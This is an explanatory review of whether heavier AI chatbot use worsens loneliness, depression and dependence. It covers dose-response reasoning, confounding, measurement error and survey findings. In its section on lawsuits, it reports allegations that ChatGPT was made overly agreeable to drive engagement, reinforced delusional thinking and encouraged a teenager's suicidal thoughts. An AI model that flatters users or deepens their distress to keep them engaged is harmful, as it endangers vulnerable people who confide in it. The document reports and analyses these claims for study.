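# Does heavier chatbot use worsen mental health? Dose, response and cause

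## Chatbots, mental health and the idea of a dose

AI chatbots are computer programs that talk with people in text or speech. Most users want information or help with writing and work, but some also want comfort, advice about personal troubles, friendship or romance. Psychologists, psychiatrists and regulators disagree about what this does to mental health. Much of the disagreement is about whether heavier use makes people lonelier, more distressed or more delusional, or whether lonely and distressed people use chatbots more.

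Researchers on this question have borrowed the word *dose* from pharmacology. A dose of chatbot use is an amount of exposure, which can be measured as minutes a day, number of messages, months of use, or the setting of a feature of the bot, such as how warmly it talks. A *dose-response relationship* is a pattern in which the outcome changes as the dose changes, though not necessarily in a straight line. The main difficulty is that this pattern can appear even when the dose doesn't cause the outcome.

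### How many people use chatbots for company or support

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that its chatbot, ChatGPT, has more than 1 billion weekly active users. A weekly active user may have typed a single question, so this figure shows how many people are exposed but not their dose.

Only a minority of people use chatbots for social or emotional purposes, though estimates of its size depend on the question asked. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI* (2026). Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42% of those adults used chatbots to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults who use the internet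 have significant emotional or social dealings with AI. This figure is higher partly because it excludes adults who don't use the internet, but probably more because it covers a broader category of use.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults before an experiment. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The sample matched the census, but the participants had agreed to talk to an AI for a month, which may push the numbers up somewhat.

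Younger people do more of this. One in five US adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Among Americans aged 12 to 21, 13.1% have used generative AI for mental health advice, according to an earlier survey cited in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026). Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people around the world and found that 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). At least about 26% of the sample must have had both, so most of the young people with an AI companion also had a strong in-person friendship.

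### Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants

A *companion chatbot* is one that people use mainly for friendship, romance or role-play, usually because its maker built it for that. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. A *general-purpose assistant*, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a chatbot for many tasks, and some people also confide in it. Hopkins and colleagues exclude chatbots that developers build and test as treatments for depression or anxiety, because trials of these chatbots provide little evidence about the products most people have on their phones.

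Social use in the British sample happened mostly on general-purpose AI, which 68% used, while 5% used AI made specifically for companionship. A study of Replika users therefore covers a small and unusual part of the population, and a study of ChatGPT users includes both people who confide in it and people who use it for practical tasks such as debugging spreadsheets.

That mixture complicates any measure of dose. Three hours a day of role-play with a simulated partner and three hours of editing contracts count as the same amount of use, but we wouldn't expect them to affect loneliness in the same way. Kirk and colleagues also found that heavy AI users were 11 times more likely than others to have sought companionship or support from it. A researcher who counts only hours therefore cannot tell whether a pattern is due to the amount of use or the kind of use.

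### Lawsuits and official concern

Some of the pressure for an answer comes from lawsuits. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had had such thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. Researchers studying whole populations also argue over whether chatbot use worsens mental health or the problems come first.

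State governments followed. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, and that it can reinforce delusional thinking. This is close to a dose-response claim, in which the design increases use and heavier use causes harm. But the suits are based on consumer protection law, so they also depend on what OpenAI told customers about safety. OpenAI points to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds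 that the allegations may all date from before August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

Health bodies have also raised concerns, following early warnings from psychiatrists that chatbots could contribute to psychosis. According to Hopkins and colleagues, the World Health Organization warned in March 2026 that turning to generative AI for comfort had become a public mental health concern, especially among young people. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Yam (2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than think they help.

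Hopkins and colleagues cite OpenAI's count that more than 1.2 million ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Any product with as many users as ChatGPT will reach many people in crisis. We can't tell from this count, or from a single tragic case, whether the conversations harmed those people, helped them or did neither. Answering that requires comparing people with different exposures to chatbots.

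### From poisons to cigarettes

The idea that harm depends on amount comes from toxicology. In 1538 the physician Paracelsus wrote that all things are poison and that "solely the dose determines that a thing is not a poison", in the translation that Grandjean (2016) uses in *Paracelsus Revisited*. *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)* observes that readers have taken the familiar paraphrase, "the dose makes the poison", to mean that harm rises in proportion to dose. The original, however, is about doses low enough to be harmless. Toxicologists turned it into the idea of a threshold, and they still look for the highest tested dose at which they find no adverse effect.

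The relationship between chatbot use and harm could take several shapes. Harm might rise steadily with every hour of use. It might appear only above two hours a day. Or the curve might change direction, with moderate users better off than both abstainers and heavy users. Hormones and the chemicals that interfere with them often produce curves that change direction, and a researcher who fits a straight line to such a curve can miss the effect entirely.

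The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill did the most to bring the idea of dose from toxicology into arguments about cause. In January 1965 he spoke to the Royal Society of Medicine about how to decide whether an observed association is causal. In *The Environment and Disease*, he offered nine viewpoints, the fifth of which was the "biological gradient", or dose-response curve. His example was smoking among British doctors. Each year lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers, compared with 0.57 per 1,000 of those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 of those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 of those who smoked 25 or more. Hill thought this increase added "a very great deal" to the simpler evidence that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers. If light smokers had died of it more often than heavy smokers, he would have needed a much more complicated explanation.

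The gradient strengthens the case that smoking causes cancer because any rival explanation must account for it too. If something other than smoking caused the cancers, it would have to be more common among smokers, even more common among heavy smokers, and powerful enough to produce death rates 8, 20 and 32 times those of non-smokers. Hill argued that anything so closely tied to the number of cigarettes smoked should be easy to detect, and nobody had detected it. He did not treat the gradient as proof, and he said that none of his nine viewpoints was decisive or indispensable.

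### How a gradient can mislead

The argument is weaker when a rival explanation is easy to find. In an invented example, a researcher scores the loneliness of 300 chatbot users on a scale from 0 to 100. There are three levels of use, with 100 users at each.

| Daily use | People who live with others (average loneliness) | People who live alone (average loneliness) | Average loneliness of all 100 |
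|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90 (30) | 10 (60) | 33 |
| 1 hour | 70 (30) | 30 (60) | 39 |
| 3 hours | 40 (30) | 60 (60) | 48 |

Loneliness rises at every step down the last column, by 15 points in total, but the average stays the same down both middle columns. The chatbot has no effect on anyone in this population. The last column rises because people who live alone are lonelier and also have more empty evenings, so there are more of them in the heavy-use row.

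Living alone is a *confounder* here, meaning a prior cause of both chatbot use and the outcome, which can make the two move together without either causing the other. If a researcher asked people whether they lived alone and compared only those who gave the same answer, the gradient would vanish. Without that information, the researcher would report a clean dose-response relationship. A crude question would remove only some of the false gradient, because it would misclassify people such as a student who shares a flat with others but never speaks to them.

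Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, make the same point with alcohol and tuberculosis. Each increase in overcrowded housing could raise both drinking and infection, producing a gradient between them. They conclude that a dose-response relationship may deserve less weight than people usually give it. This conflicts with GRADE, the most widely adopted system for rating medical evidence, which moves a non-randomised study up a grade for showing a gradient.

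Hill's defence of the smoking gradient does not transfer well to chatbots. Lung cancer was rare in non-smokers, and no rival cause rose with the number of cigarettes smoked. Loneliness is common and has many causes, several of which (bereavement, unemployment, depression, poor sleep) plausibly give people more time to spend with a chatbot. Critics can therefore point to specific alternative explanations, which researchers have to measure.

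Confounding can also hide a real harm. Grandjean gives the example of seafood, which contains both mercury and nutrients whose benefits mask the mercury's damage. Similarly, if a company's heaviest chatbot users were its best-paid and best-connected staff, chatbot use could be making them lonelier even if the data showed no relationship between use and loneliness. A true cause also does not always produce a gradient. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* cites inhaled steroids for asthma, where researchers presume an effect on lung function but have found no dose-response relationship.

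*Reverse causation* means that the supposed outcome causes the use. A man whose marriage ends becomes lonely, starts talking to a chatbot every night, and turns up in a survey as a lonely heavy user. Hill asked, "which is the cart and which the horse?" We can't tell from a survey that measures everybody once, because the table above would look the same if loneliness directly increased hours of use.

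An *effect modifier* is a trait that makes the effect of the same dose larger or smaller. For example, two hours of nightly conversation with a chatbot might do nothing to most people but harm someone with a history of psychosis. Averages can hide such differences completely. In a British birth cohort that Grandjean describes, mercury in umbilical cord tissue showed no correlation with children's IQ at age 8, but among children with a particular genetic predisposition, each doubling of exposure was associated with a loss of up to 6 IQ points.

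Vulnerability can be a confounder or an effect modifier, and people who argue about chatbots often switch between the two. If vulnerable people merely use chatbots more, vulnerability is a confounder and the chatbot isn't causing the harm. It is an effect modifier if the same dose hurts vulnerable people more, which would mean the chatbot is harming a minority of users. Both can be true at once, and showing that the people whose mental health worsened were already unwell doesn't distinguish between them.

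*Randomisation* deals with both confounders and reverse causation by letting chance set the dose. If a coin toss decides which of 1,000 volunteers talk to a chatbot for half an hour a day, the two groups will have about the same number of people who live alone, and of people with traits that nobody thought to measure. Loneliness at the outset cannot influence the toss. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what luck would produce, is then due to the assignment. This protection covers only what chance decided, so if volunteers choose how long to chat, comparing long and short chatters has all the problems listed in the table.

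### Reading the numbers

Loneliness questionnaires use different scales, so researchers often convert results into *standard deviations* (SDs), which measure how widely people's scores spread. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If scores in the invented table had an SD of 20 points, the 15-point gap between the lightest and heaviest chatbot users would be 0.75 SD.

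An *odds ratio* compares the odds of something in two groups, where odds are the number of people with a trait divided by the number without it. In the table, the odds of living alone are 60 to 40 among the three-hour chatbot users and 10 to 90 among the 15-minute users, so the odds ratio is 13.5. The share of people living alone is only six times as large. Odds ratios always look more dramatic than ratios of shares when the trait is common, and news reports regularly confuse the two. Kirk and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.98 per year of age for having sought companionship or support from AI. The effect looks tiny, but it compounds with each year, so the odds for someone 30 years older are about 55% as high.

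A *confidence interval* is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The method for calculating a 95% interval produces a range that contains the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies. Pew found that 10% of 5,119 adults use chatbots for emotional support. Simple random sampling would give an interval of roughly 9.2% to 10.8% for that figure, and the weighting that pollsters apply widens it a little.

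Intervals matter most when a study finds "no effect". Suppose a trial estimates that an extra hour of chatbot use a day changes loneliness by between −0.05 and +0.30 SD. That interval includes both zero and an increase that would matter a good deal across a billion users. Grandjean complains that people in his field read such results as proof of safety, when the study was too imprecise to tell.

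## How chatbot use and its outcomes are measured

A study's precision depends on how well researchers measure things as well as on how many people take part. Chatbot use is hard to measure, partly because people can spend the same amount of time on very different conversations. One user might spend an hour a day getting help with code, while another spends an hour a night telling a chatbot about his failing marriage.

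### What counts as a dose

| Measure of dose | Dana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on a day of use | 60 | 60 |
| Messages on a day of use | 60 | 20 |
| Days of use a month | 20 | 30 |
| Months since first use | 30 | 3 |
| Share of messages about feelings or relationships | 0% | 90% |
| Most private thing disclosed | Her employer's name | An affair he has told nobody about |
| Features of the bot | Brisk text assistant | Warm voice that remembers him |

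Dana and Tom have the same daily dose when it is measured in minutes. Dana sends three times as many messages as Tom and has spent about 600 hours with chatbots in total, compared with his 90. Tom has the higher dose by days of use and by every measure of content.

Researchers need some theory of how chatbot use might cause harm before they can decide what to count. If confiding in a chatbot makes people lonelier, a researcher who counts messages will miss the harm to someone who confides in a chatbot but sends few messages. But someone who sends many small, unemotional requests could also be at risk. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, suggest that assistants may reduce people's social contact by answering small questions they would otherwise have asked a friend or colleague. This is a form of *social displacement*,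 the hypothesis that time or requests given to a chatbot replace contact with people. If it is right, the number of requests may matter more than how emotional they are.

Time spent in text chats is hard to measure because logs record when each message was sent, but not whether the person spent the gap reading, writing or doing something else. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, estimates this time with a rule of thumb that counts gaps of up to a minute in full and longer gaps as 15 seconds.

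Suppose the chatbot always answers within five seconds. Dana sends a message every minute, so all her gaps count in full and she scores 60 minutes. Tom takes almost three minutes to read each answer and write his next message. Each of his 20 exchanges counts as 20 seconds, so his hour counts as under 7 minutes. Phang and colleagues checked the rule against voice conversations, where they knew the true length, and found that its estimates broadly tracked that length but tended to be too low. They still preferred it to counting messages, because people often pack several questions into one typed message but tend to ask them one at a time when speaking.

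Researchers who study companion chatbots often measure the amount of use separately from its content. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It measured intensity of interaction, use for companionship, and self-disclosure separately. People who interacted more intensely at the start used the chatbot more for companionship and disclosed more to it a year later. Because these doses tend to rise together, measuring one partly captures the others. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) measured disclosure from conversations that Character.AI users donated, using a language model to group the messages by how much they revealed.

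Closeness to the AI can also serve as a measure of dose. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed answers from 467 British and American adults who used AI socially. Each had picked one of seven drawings of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to their AI. People with stronger practical motives also tended to have stronger companionship motives, so Dana and Tom are extremes and many people are a bit of both. Participants spent an average of about 5.5 hours a week with their AI (SD 7.5 hours). Since hours can't fall below zero, an SD larger than the average means that a few people with very long hours pulled the average up.

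Researchers can randomly assign only some doses. Kirk and colleagues controlled how warmly their chatbot talked, so they could randomly assign participants to different levels of warmth. Researchers can't do this with past use, such as a volunteer's three years of using ChatGPT.

### OpenAI and MIT's analysis of emotional use

In late 2024, Phang and colleagues measured the content of conversations on ChatGPT. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to the chatbot aloud, because they expected speech to draw out more emotion than typing. They compared a random sample of voice mode users with *power users*, who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

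The team wrote 25 *classifiers*, which are questions that a language model answers about a conversation. No human read the conversations. One question is whether the chatbot calls the user something like "honey" or "sweetie". Five broad classifiers cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The team ran the 20 narrower ones only on conversations that had triggered a relevant broad one. In all, they ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations.

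Power users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample, in some cases more than twice as often. The differences among power users were much larger. For about 6,000 of them who spoke mostly English, the team calculated the share of each person's conversations that triggered each classifier. On most classifiers, most people scored at or near zero, often below 1% of conversations. Emotional signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of these users, and for a small number of people they appeared in more than half of all conversations.

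That is the top tenth of a group chosen for extreme use, so we can't infer that a tenth of ChatGPT users talk like this. The share among all users is presumably much smaller, which would make harm hard to detect in an average. If chatbots made 1% of users lonelier by a full SD and didn't affect anyone else, average loneliness would rise by 0.01 SD, too little for an ordinary study to detect.

Phang and colleagues followed the heavy voice users for three months and, for each person with at least 14 days of use, fitted a line to the daily share of emotional conversations. Most lines were flat or sloped down, and a minority rose. The downward slopes are hard to interpret because people entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use, and we would expect many of them to return towards their normal habits anyway. The team could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or something in the person's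 life caused the rises.

The researchers also offered an 11-question survey on ChatGPT's website and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users answered much like the other respondents, though they were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. Only a minority in either group did so. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for around 400 people, and those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the emotional classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect real differences in how people relate to ChatGPT.

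The survey has a selection problem because people chose whether to answer, and it appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started out on phones. More importantly for our question, the platform analysis included no loneliness or depression scale, so it provides no evidence about what emotional use does to people, though it is good evidence about how unevenly that use is spread. The 981-person trial that the same team ran alongside the analysis did include such scales.

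In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones. Phang and colleagues found no clear gap of this kind when they assigned people to voice or text, so voice itself may not make people more emotional. They suspect that people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak.

### How much chatbot use is emotional

Later studies differ widely on the emotional share of chatbot use, mostly because they count different things. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by Chatterji and colleagues, in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of the same research, classifies 11% of messages as "expressing", rather than asking for information or getting a task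 done.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 140,000 messages that 52 people donated from their own accounts. In about 22% of the messages, the person wanted an explanation, a judgement, a decision or some wording on a personal or subjective matter. A question about whether to quit a job would count here, but probably not as "relationships or personal reflection". *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) classifies 55% to 64% of conversations in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan as *personal*, a still broader category that covers everything except work and coursework, including health questions and Urdu translation. Uses also differ by country. Self-reflection stands out in Brazil, and *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found more writing and self-expression, and less practical guidance, than in global data.

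A person's dose also changes over time. The donors in Cheng and colleagues' study roughly doubled their number of messages each year, and their requests for the AI to judge, decide or write something for them grew slightly faster. A person's use in the last month is therefore a poor estimate of their use over the past three years.

Much of the evidence on chatbot use comes from the companies that sell chatbots. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes an independent alternative, the AI Observatory, which pools 85,633 conversations from seven existing datasets with users' consent. Scott, in *AI Observatory*, writes that usage reports often exclude nearly half of real conversations, which skews them towards favourable results. If intimate conversations are excluded more often than others, the published shares of emotional use are too low. Independent collections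 may also be unrepresentative, because people who share their chat logs may differ from those who don't.

### Reported use and logged use

Most studies of chatbots and mental health ask people how much they use chatbots, and people are bad at estimating this. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that they would use AI on 33% of tasks but used it on 47%. On easy tasks, they predicted 20% and used it on 38%. People also misjudge what they use AI for. Cheng and colleagues asked people who had donated their chat logs how they mainly used AI for personal questions, and only 12 of 52 named the most frequent use in their logs. The donors tended to underestimate how often they asked the AI to tell them what to think or do.

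Researchers have studied the gap between reported and logged use for longer with social media and phones. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes an early study in which 49 students reported 145 minutes of Facebook a day, while software on their computers logged 26. Some of the difference must be Facebook use on phones, which the software didn't record. According to *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*, a meta-analysis found that fewer than 10% of people's screen-time reports came within 5% of the logged time. Indeemo's *Why nobody can tell you how they use AI* cites a 2021 meta-analysis of 106 effect sizes by Parry and colleagues, in which reported and logged media use correlated only moderately.

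Average self-reported use can match average logged use even when individuals misreport their own. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared 495 adolescents' reports with data from tracking software on their phones. The software logged an average of 1.64 hours of social media use a day, and the adolescents afterwards reported an average of 1.63. If half of them had overestimated their use by an hour and the other half had underestimated it by an hour, the averages would still have matched. Voncken (2025) compared surveys of ChatGPT use with donated logs but didn't link the two for any individual, so it can't rule out such errors either.

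Errors like these matter even when they are completely random. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot for 2 hours a day and average 40 on a loneliness scale, while another 100 use it for 4 hours and average 50. The true slope is 5 points per hour. Suppose also that, by chance, half of each group reports an hour too little and the other half an hour too much.

| Reported hours | Who gives this answer | Average loneliness |
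|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 two-hour users | 40 |
| 3 | 50 two-hour users and 50 four-hour users | 45 |
| 5 | 50 four-hour users | 50 |

Loneliness now rises by 10 points over 4 reported hours, or 2.5 points per hour. The errors have halved the slope, even though they average zero and nobody misreported their loneliness. This effect is called *regression dilution*. When error is random, the observed slope equals the true slope multiplied by *V* / (*V* + *E*), where *V* is the variance (the SD squared) of true use and *E* is the variance of the errors. Both equal 1 here, so the fraction is one half. It also equals the square of the correlation between reported and true use. If that correlation is 0.5, the observed slope is only a quarter of the true slope, and a study could easily miss a real effect. A bigger sample doesn't correct this, because it makes the estimate more precise but leaves the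 slope too small.

Reporting error that depends on mood is a more serious problem because it can make chatbot use and mental health appear related when they aren't. If lonely people overestimate their hours and others don't, reported use will rise with loneliness even if everyone uses the chatbot equally. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites a review in which people who made larger errors in estimating their media use were also more depressed, lonelier and less satisfied with life.

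Research on screens shows signs of this bias. In the study of 495 adolescents, internalizing symptoms (such as anxiety and low mood) were correlated with the social media use participants reported for the past year, but not with the use the software logged. More broadly, according to *Stress and Mood Associations*, studies that link screen time to low wellbeing typically rely on self-reports, while studies that use logs usually find weak correlations or none. Random error in the reports would instead make the self-reported link the weaker one. A likely explanation is that people in a low mood remember or describe their use differently, though a year of reported use and a shorter period of logged use are also somewhat different measures.

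Taking part in a study can also change what people report. Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. Two weeks after the ban ended, they reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the comparison group. Among the roughly three quarters of respondents who shared their usage data, recorded use did not differ significantly between the groups. People who have recently given up AI assistants may feel, or want to say, that they have cut down.

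Logs record chatbot use more accurately than people remember it, but they are incomplete. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes a study of more than 14 million website visits in which AI made up less than 1% of most people's browsing. Browsing history leaves out conversations in phone apps, where people probably do a good deal of their late-night confiding.

### The shape of the curve

If harm rises steadily with use, the relationship is *linear*, and going from five hours to six adds as much loneliness as going from zero to one. If harm starts only above some level of use, there is a *threshold*. If moderate users do best, a graph of wellbeing against use is an *inverted U*, and a graph of loneliness against use is a U.

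Researchers who study screen time call the inverted U the *Goldilocks hypothesis*. It holds that moderate use is harmless and perhaps useful in a connected world, while too much crowds out other activities and too little leaves people out. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein tested it in 2017 on survey answers from more than 120,000 English 15-year-olds. Wellbeing rose with use up to a point and then declined. On weekdays the turning point ranged from under two hours for video games to over four hours for computers, and the decline beyond it was small. The teenagers estimated their own hours and answered only once, so the curve is open to confounding and reverse causation. Teenagers who used no screens in the 2010s were unusual, and some of them may have had low wellbeing for other reasons, such as illness or poverty.

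The same could happen with chatbots as non-users become rarer. If the remaining non-users are disproportionately poor, ill or isolated, moderate users will look better off than non-users even if chatbots help no one.

Surveys can easily miss a threshold, meaning a level of use at which the link with mental health changes sharply. The questionnaire in *Safety Nudges* (2026) sensibly has people look through their chat history before estimating how many messages they send a day, but its top answer is "more than 20". Someone who sends 21 messages and someone who sends 300 give the same answer, so this question can't reveal a threshold at 100. Random error in reported use also blurs a threshold, because each reported level then mixes people whose actual use is above the threshold with people below it, and a sharp change looks gradual. Very heavy users are also scarce. In a sample of 1,000 people,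 the top 1% is 10 people, so a few unusual cases can distort the results for that group in either direction.

### Loneliness, mood and wellbeing

Many researchers measure loneliness with some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. On its eight-item form, respondents rate how often statements such as "I lack companionship" and "I feel left out" apply to them. In their trial, Phang and colleagues scored each answer from 1 to 4, reversed the scores for positively worded items and took the average. They also measured social contact with family and friends on a six-item scale, scored from 0 to 5. How lonely people feel does not always match how much social contact they have.

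Some surveys instead ask a single question, such as how often the person feels isolated. This is quicker, but one careless answer determines the whole score, whereas careless answers partly cancel out on an eight-item scale. Random error in an outcome is less of a problem than random error in the dose, because it leaves the slope in points unchanged on average, though it makes the estimate less certain. It also widens the spread of scores, so the same effect looks smaller in standard deviations.

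Depression scales measure symptoms. The PHQ-9, which doctors also use, records how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine problems, including low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of self-harm, and gives a total from 0 to 27. Wellbeing scales measure positive experiences, such as feeling cheerful or finding life interesting. A person's score can change on one of these scales and not the others, so "mental health" is too vague to serve as an outcome.

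Sahandi and Banks sorted their participants into five groups, from people who treated the AI as a tool to people who had an intimate bond with it. Groups with closer bonds reported much more *relatedness*, the sense that a relationship provides care, closeness and belonging, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. A study that measured only relatedness would therefore make AI companions look far better for people than one that measured only loneliness.

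Effects in this field are often around 0.1 SD, which is about how much loneliness fell in Zhao and colleagues' trial. If answers on the eight-item loneliness scale are summed rather than averaged, totals run from 8 to 32. Assuming an SD of 5 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is half a point. The average would change by that much if half of the people moved one step on one question, for example from "rarely" to "sometimes" feeling left out. With the same SD on the PHQ-9, the effect would also be half a point, whereas clinicians usually look for a change of about 5 points in a patient.

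Half a point is trivial for one person, but an average rise of half a point could mean that everyone gets half a point lonelier, or that one person in ten gets 5 points lonelier while the rest stay the same. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because emotional use is so concentrated. Even a uniform shift matters across a large population. If scores follow a bell curve, about 23 people in 1,000 score more than 2 SDs above the average. Moving everyone up by 0.1 SD raises the number above that same cutoff to about 29.

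### Emotional dependence and problematic use

*Emotional dependence* means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being separated from it. *Problematic use* is compulsive or excessive use that harms other parts of life. Phang and colleagues measured dependence with the Affective Dependence Scale, which covers things like intense longing for a partner. They measured problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which covers preoccupation, withdrawal, loss of control and using ChatGPT to change one's mood. Both scales run from 1 to 5.

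Scores on scales of "problematic use" partly measure use itself. Someone who never opens ChatGPT can't be preoccupied with it or miss it, and will score near the bottom however unwell they are. Suppose 3 of the 10 questions on such a scale ask about things that naturally increase with hours of use, such as often thinking about the chatbot. Two equally healthy people give the same answers to the other seven questions, but the heavier user answers 4 on those three and the lighter user answers 2. Their average scores then differ by 0.6 points. If the standard deviation is also 0.6, the heavier user scores one standard deviation higher on "problematic use" despite being just as healthy.

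Practical reliance can look like attachment too. Phang and colleagues asked survey respondents how strongly they agreed that they would be upset to go without ChatGPT for a while. Dana might well agree because she relies on it for work, just as an accountant would be upset to lose spreadsheets. The classifiers also count frustration during downtime as a sign of distress at the chatbot being unavailable, so her frustration at an outage an hour before a deadline could make her look dependent.

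Relying on self-reported use can also inflate the association between use and addiction scores, because people who think of themselves as heavy users may both give high estimates of their hours and agree that they use a technology too much. In the study of 495 adolescents, the standardised association between social media use and social media addiction scores was 0.15 for self-reported use and 0.06 for logged use.

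Real distress at losing a chatbot is a harm in itself. But a finding that dependence rises with hours of use is much weaker evidence of damage than a finding that loneliness does, because some dependence questions ask about amount of use, whereas the loneliness questions don't mention chatbots. Researchers can reduce this overlap by dropping the questions about amount of use, or by checking whether, among people who use a chatbot for the same number of hours, dependence scores predict problems such as lost sleep, missed work or fewer evenings with friends.

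## Surveys of heavy users and the problem of prior vulnerability

Many claims that heavy chatbot use harms people are based on surveys in which each person answers only once. These surveys can measure how much worse off heavy users are, but not whether they were already worse off before they started using chatbots.

### Depression among daily users

In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 adults in April and May 2025. They drew respondents from online survey panels and used quotas and weights to match the US population. Respondents reported how often they used AI, on a seven-step scale from never to multiple times a day, and filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Just over half said they never used AI. About 10% used it daily, half of them several times a day.

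Among daily users, 32.0% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, the usual threshold for at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. The researchers then adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. Daily users still had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression (95% interval 1.15 to 1.46). Because depression was common in this sample, this means daily users were only about 20% more likely to have it than everyone else.

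People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher for depression than people who never used it (0.55 to 1.62), and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37). Those differences are 0.16 and 0.13 SD, or about a fifth of the 5-point change clinicians look for in a patient. The heaviest users were no more depressed than the once-a-day users, so the top of the usage scale shows no gradient like the one Hill described for smoking. This measure of dose is crude, though, because it counts how often people use AI but not how long they spend on it.

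Perlis and colleagues write in their summary that the association was stronger "among younger users", which is misleading. Daily users had 1.32 times the odds of at least moderate depression at ages 25 to 44 (1.13 to 1.54) and 1.54 times the odds at ages 45 to 64 (1.24 to 1.92). There was no significant association in adults under 25 or over 64, but the estimates for those groups are imprecise because the sample had only 214 daily users aged 18 to 24 and 155 aged 65 or over. The survey provides little evidence about young adults and none about teenagers.

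The researchers also asked whether people used AI for work, school or personal purposes. Personal use was associated with PHQ-9 scores 0.31 points higher (0.10 to 0.52), while work and school use showed no significant association. This fits the idea that the kind of use matters more than the amount. But 87% of daily users reported personal use, a category that can include both looking up recipes and seeking advice about a failing marriage.

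Adjusting for social media use didn't change the results, and Perlis and colleagues take this as a sign that being online a lot doesn't fully explain the association. I give this less weight than they do because only about 20% of the sample reported daily social media use, which looks low for American adults. If the survey measured social media use badly, adjusting for it would remove little of its influence.

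### Companion chatbots: intensity and purpose

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, asked in more detail what people used chatbots for. They surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026; an earlier version was titled *The Rise of AI Companions*.

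*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026) measures dose with an "intensity" score, which averages seven questions listed in its supplement. Only one asks about time spent per day. Another asks how many chatbots the person feels at ease talking to about private matters, and the other five ask how much the person agrees with statements, such as one about being proud to tell people they use chatbots. A high score therefore reflects enthusiasm as well as heavy use. The outcome is the average of six questions on wellbeing, which cover life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

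After adjustment for age, gender, being single and months of use, people with higher intensity scores had higher wellbeing. But the 11.8% who said they used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on wellbeing than other users of the same intensity (0.25 to 0.70 lower). This gap was wider among more intense users because wellbeing was 0.30 higher for each step in intensity among people with other motives, but about the same at every level among companionship users, whose slope was 0.31 lower.

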